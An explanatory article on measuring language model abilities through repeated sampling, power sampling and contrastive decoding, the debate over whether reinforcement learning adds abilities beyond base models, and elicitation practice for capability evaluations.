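| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A benchmark's pass@k is averaged over its problems, and it can distinguish models that have the same single-answer accuracy. A model that solves every problem 10% of the time has a single-answer accuracy of 10%, and so does a model that always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. With 100 attempts per problem, the first model reaches almost 100%, while the second stays at 10%. LLaMA-65B's gain from voting on MATH suggests that it solved some problems only some of the time.

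Sampling can also reach answers that contrastive decoding cannot. If the expert gives the right token a probability of 0.02 and the top token 0.60, the plausibility mask removes the right token every time. Plain sampling picks it once in 50 attempts on average, so there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 solutions contains it. The advantage is often smaller with the settings researchers use. Those who report pass@k commonly sample at a temperature of 0.6, which raises the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities from 30 to 1 to about 290 to 1, and they often discard the least probable tokens.

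Somebody still has to recognise the right answer among the samples. At a success rate of 1%, a hundred samples contain about 99 wrong solutions, and a vote would find the right one only if the wrong answers were extremely scattered. Programs are easier to check because they can be tested. Asking the model to judge its own work may not help. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B, when prompted to assess its answers, rated its first answer correct on every question from GSM8K and MATH500.

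A model can also match the answer key by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right 0.1% of the time. With 1,024 blind guesses per problem, a model would get at least one right answer on about 64% of the problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct.

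Repeated failure is also limited evidence. If 256 attempts all fail, the chance of success on each attempt, p, is probably below about 1.2%, but it need not be zero.

### Sharpening a model's own distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested how well a model can solve problems using only its own probabilities, without an answer key or a second model. Their method, power sampling, draws whole solutions with probability proportional to p^4, where p is now the model's probability for the entire solution. If the model gives one solution twice the probability of another, power sampling is 16 times as likely to draw it as the other.

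Lowering the temperature to 1/4 raises probabilities to the same power as power sampling does, but one token at a time, which can give the opposite result. In an example from *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), a model starts a solution with a guess 60% of the time and with a plan 40% of the time. The low temperature raises the guess's share to 84%. If the plan has only one continuation and the guess splits evenly among three, the four complete solutions have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and power sampling chooses the plan 84% of the time.

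Nobody can list every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximate this distribution. The model writes 192 tokens at a low temperature. The algorithm then picks a random point in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. It keeps or rejects the new version based on the probability the model assigns to each version, with a correction for how likely the rewriting step is to produce each one. After ten rewrites, the model writes the next 192 tokens. On MATH500, this takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

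The table shows some of the results, as percentages. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. The last column gives results for the models after reinforcement learning on MATH's training problems.

| Model and test | No adjustment | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
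| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

The first row is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had most of the ability that reinforcement learning seemed to give it. But a low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling added there. The remaining 5.8 points are about two standard errors on 500 problems. This extra gain is probably real, because power sampling beat low temperature in all nine combinations of three models and three tests with checkable answers.

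Whether power sampling helps also depends on how the samples are used. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Haohui Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) used it to generate the eight solutions for a vote. Accuracy was lower than with a vote over ordinary samples in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 18.5 points. In a representative case, the total probability of correct solutions rose, but the probability of the leading wrong answer rose more.

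A vote adds up the support from different solutions that reach the same answer, and power sampling can weaken that combined support. Suppose three correct solutions have probabilities of 0.2 each and one wrong solution has 0.3. The right answer leads by 0.6 to 0.3. If power sampling raises each probability to the fourth power, the wrong answer leads by 63% to 37%. An evaluator who saw only the vote after power sampling might conclude that the model could not do the task.

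### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

The same question arises with reinforcement learning. It improves a model's accuracy on a single attempt, but the base model (the model before this training) might have reached the same answers with more attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics, they used three sizes of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, and six tests that ranged from GSM8K to the AIME. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

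To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. The same was true for five of six AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case.

They conclude that this kind of training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but does not give it new ones. Copying a stronger model, in contrast, can evidently add abilities, since a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model whether given few or many attempts.

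They also make a weaker argument. They measured how well the base model predicted the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems, and found that it assigned them about the same likelihood as its own more typical solutions. But this measure, perplexity, averages over every token. In a 600-token solution, one decisive token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 raises perplexity by only about 1% compared with a token that is certain. A solution could therefore have ordinary perplexity under the base model even if the base model would almost never produce the decisive token.

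### Replies from both sides

Whether the two curves cross is less certain than it looks. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Chen Yang (2026) points out that neighbouring points on a pass@k curve reuse the same samples, so separate error bars can't establish a crossing. To count a crossing as real, Yang required the trained model to be clearly ahead at some number of attempts and clearly behind at a larger number. Of nine public models tested at the usual length limits, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None met it after Yang corrected for the number of comparisons.

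Length limits distort the comparison because base models often write more. One base model hit an 8,000-token limit in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for its trained version. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new problems, two trained 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base at somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts, but two 7-billion-parameter models did not.

Yang also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in several ways and gave each version up to 4,096 attempts at 3,000 problems. All four versions trained with reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, while a version trained on written solutions stayed ahead throughout. The losses came from 2% to 3% of the problems the base model had solved, on which the trained model kept repeating one wrong answer. Training could have opposite effects on problems that had seemed equally hard.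 The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, but after training it succeeded 105 times on one and never on the other.

Jinkun Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that such losses can hide real gains. They followed problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during reinforcement learning, while a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. Luck could explain part of this. A problem with a true success rate of 0.3% has a 46% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts and a 54% chance of being solved in the next 256, with no training in between.

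Their second experiment is better evidence. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on two harder benchmarks. A refined version of this method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is a gain of three problems out of 30. Also, 256 random guesses would include the correct answer to a given AIME problem 23% of the time.

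In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) reaches a conclusion closer to that of Yue and colleagues. Yang compared 20 trained models with the reasoning models they started from, giving each model eight attempts per problem. The net gain, counting problems that only the trained model solved minus those that only the original solved, was at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, about five held up when Yang sampled again or read the solutions. Under tight length limits, most of the change came from whether a model finished before reaching the limit.

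Those starting models had already learned from long written solutions, so they may have had less to gain than an ordinary base model. The definition of a new success is also strict, because it excludes any problem the original model solved even once in eight attempts, including by luck.

The two sides partly disagree about what "new" means. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can make unsolved problems solvable by improving steps the model can already do. Suppose a solution needs ten independent steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time has a 0.15% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts, while one that gets each step right 60% of the time has a 79% chance. Measured by pass@256, the improved model has gained an ability, even though it has learned no new kind of step. Contrastive decoding could have the same effect if it made each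 step more reliable, so a problem may still be within the expert's ability even if the expert never solves it in a few hundred attempts.

### Which tokens training changes

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of these gains in individual tokens. They fed solutions by trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B to both the trained and the base model, and compared the models' probabilities at every position. The probabilities were nearly the same at over 98% of positions for a version called SimpleRL, and at over 83% for DAPO, a stronger version with fewer restrictions on how far training could change it.

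They then had the base model write AIME 2024 solutions but let SimpleRL choose the token wherever the two disagreed strongly. This changed 38 tokens per solution, under 4% of the total, and raised accuracy from 8.2% to over 25%, about SimpleRL's own score. In the reverse experiment, 29 tokens from the base model lowered SimpleRL's accuracy to the base model's level.

The trained models mostly chose tokens that were already plausible under the base model. Where the models disagreed, SimpleRL's top token was among the base model's top three over 90% of the time, and DAPO's was over 80%. Contrastive decoding could therefore select many of these tokens. But about 5% of DAPO's top tokens had a base probability below 1%, and the mask would remove nearly all of those. It would also remove a token with a base probability of 5% when the base model's top token has 60%, so the share of DAPO's choices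 that contrastive decoding cannot make is probably higher than 5%.

A model that ranks the right token among its top three may also still fail to choose it. Three candidates at each of 38 positions give more than a billion billion combinations. In Meng and colleagues' mixed solutions, the choices came from a model that had trained with an answer key, so the solutions don't show that the base model could have found those choices by itself.

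### Measuring an ability in practice

Mistaking a failed method for a missing ability matters most when evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that weak elicitation can lead evaluators to seriously underestimate a model's abilities. It cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. The techniques it lists include generating several answers and choosing the best.

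An evaluator should report pass@k beside single-answer accuracy, along with the temperature, the length limit and the score that guessing would give. Differences in settings and scoring can change the result considerably. Karan and Du's unadjusted figure for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 was 49.6%. Jinkun Chen and colleagues, with a lower temperature and more lenient scoring of answer placement, got 64.5% from the same model with one attempt and 96.2% with 256. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, uses many attempts for hard problems because base models often make formatting errors and their results vary widely. It also drops the worked examples from the prompt, since these can limit how long a model reasons.

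Before trying contrast, an evaluator can measure whether it has anything to work with. This takes four steps:

1. Feed a known correct solution to both models, one token at a time.
2. Wherever the expert's top token differs from the solution's, record both models' probabilities for the two tokens.
3. Check whether the solution's token would survive the mask.
4. If it would, compute both margins and see whether the expert's advantage is large enough to change the choice at a reasonable contrast strength.

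Many of these disagreements will be harmless, such as "so" for "therefore". To find out which ones matter, the evaluator can have the expert finish the solution many times after each of the two tokens and compare the success rates. The evaluator can also use several correct solutions, including some that the expert wrote, because the expert may assign a textbook's solution a low probability only because of its style.

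The next step is to sort the errors by kind, because contrastive decoding corrected some kinds about twice as often as others in audio models. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, similarly recommends reading the transcripts of failed attempts and grouping the failures systematically. A solution that stopped at the length limit or put its answer in the wrong place needs a different fix from one that used the wrong method.

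The evaluator should tune the contrast strength on problems that don't count toward the final score. The network's guidance calls tuning on the final test "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests a handful of problems for exploration, 70% to 80% of the rest for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. With one year's 30 AIME problems, that would leave only six to nine for the final test, so it makes more sense to tune on one year's problems and test on another's. If five settings all had a true accuracy of 75% and each was scored on 240 solutions, picking the best by its final-test score would overstate its accuracy by about 3 points.

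Under the same guidance, evaluators should record and justify sampling settings such as temperature. For contrastive decoding, the record should also include the contrast strength, the mask's cutoff, and which amateur model was used and how it was trained.

If contrastive decoding fails, the evaluator should not report the score as an upper limit, because a vote, power sampling or further training may still do better. Further training is the most informative comparison, as long as the training set excludes the test problems. If a little training produces a large gain on problems that the base model already solved once in a hundred attempts, it has probably brought out an existing ability. If the base model never solved them, the training may have taught it something new.

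A model can be capable of more than its score after training suggests. In Karan and Du's experiments, Phi-3.5-mini scored 21.3% on HumanEval before reinforcement learning on mathematics and 13.4% after it. The original model scored 73.2% with power sampling, which uses the model's own probabilities.
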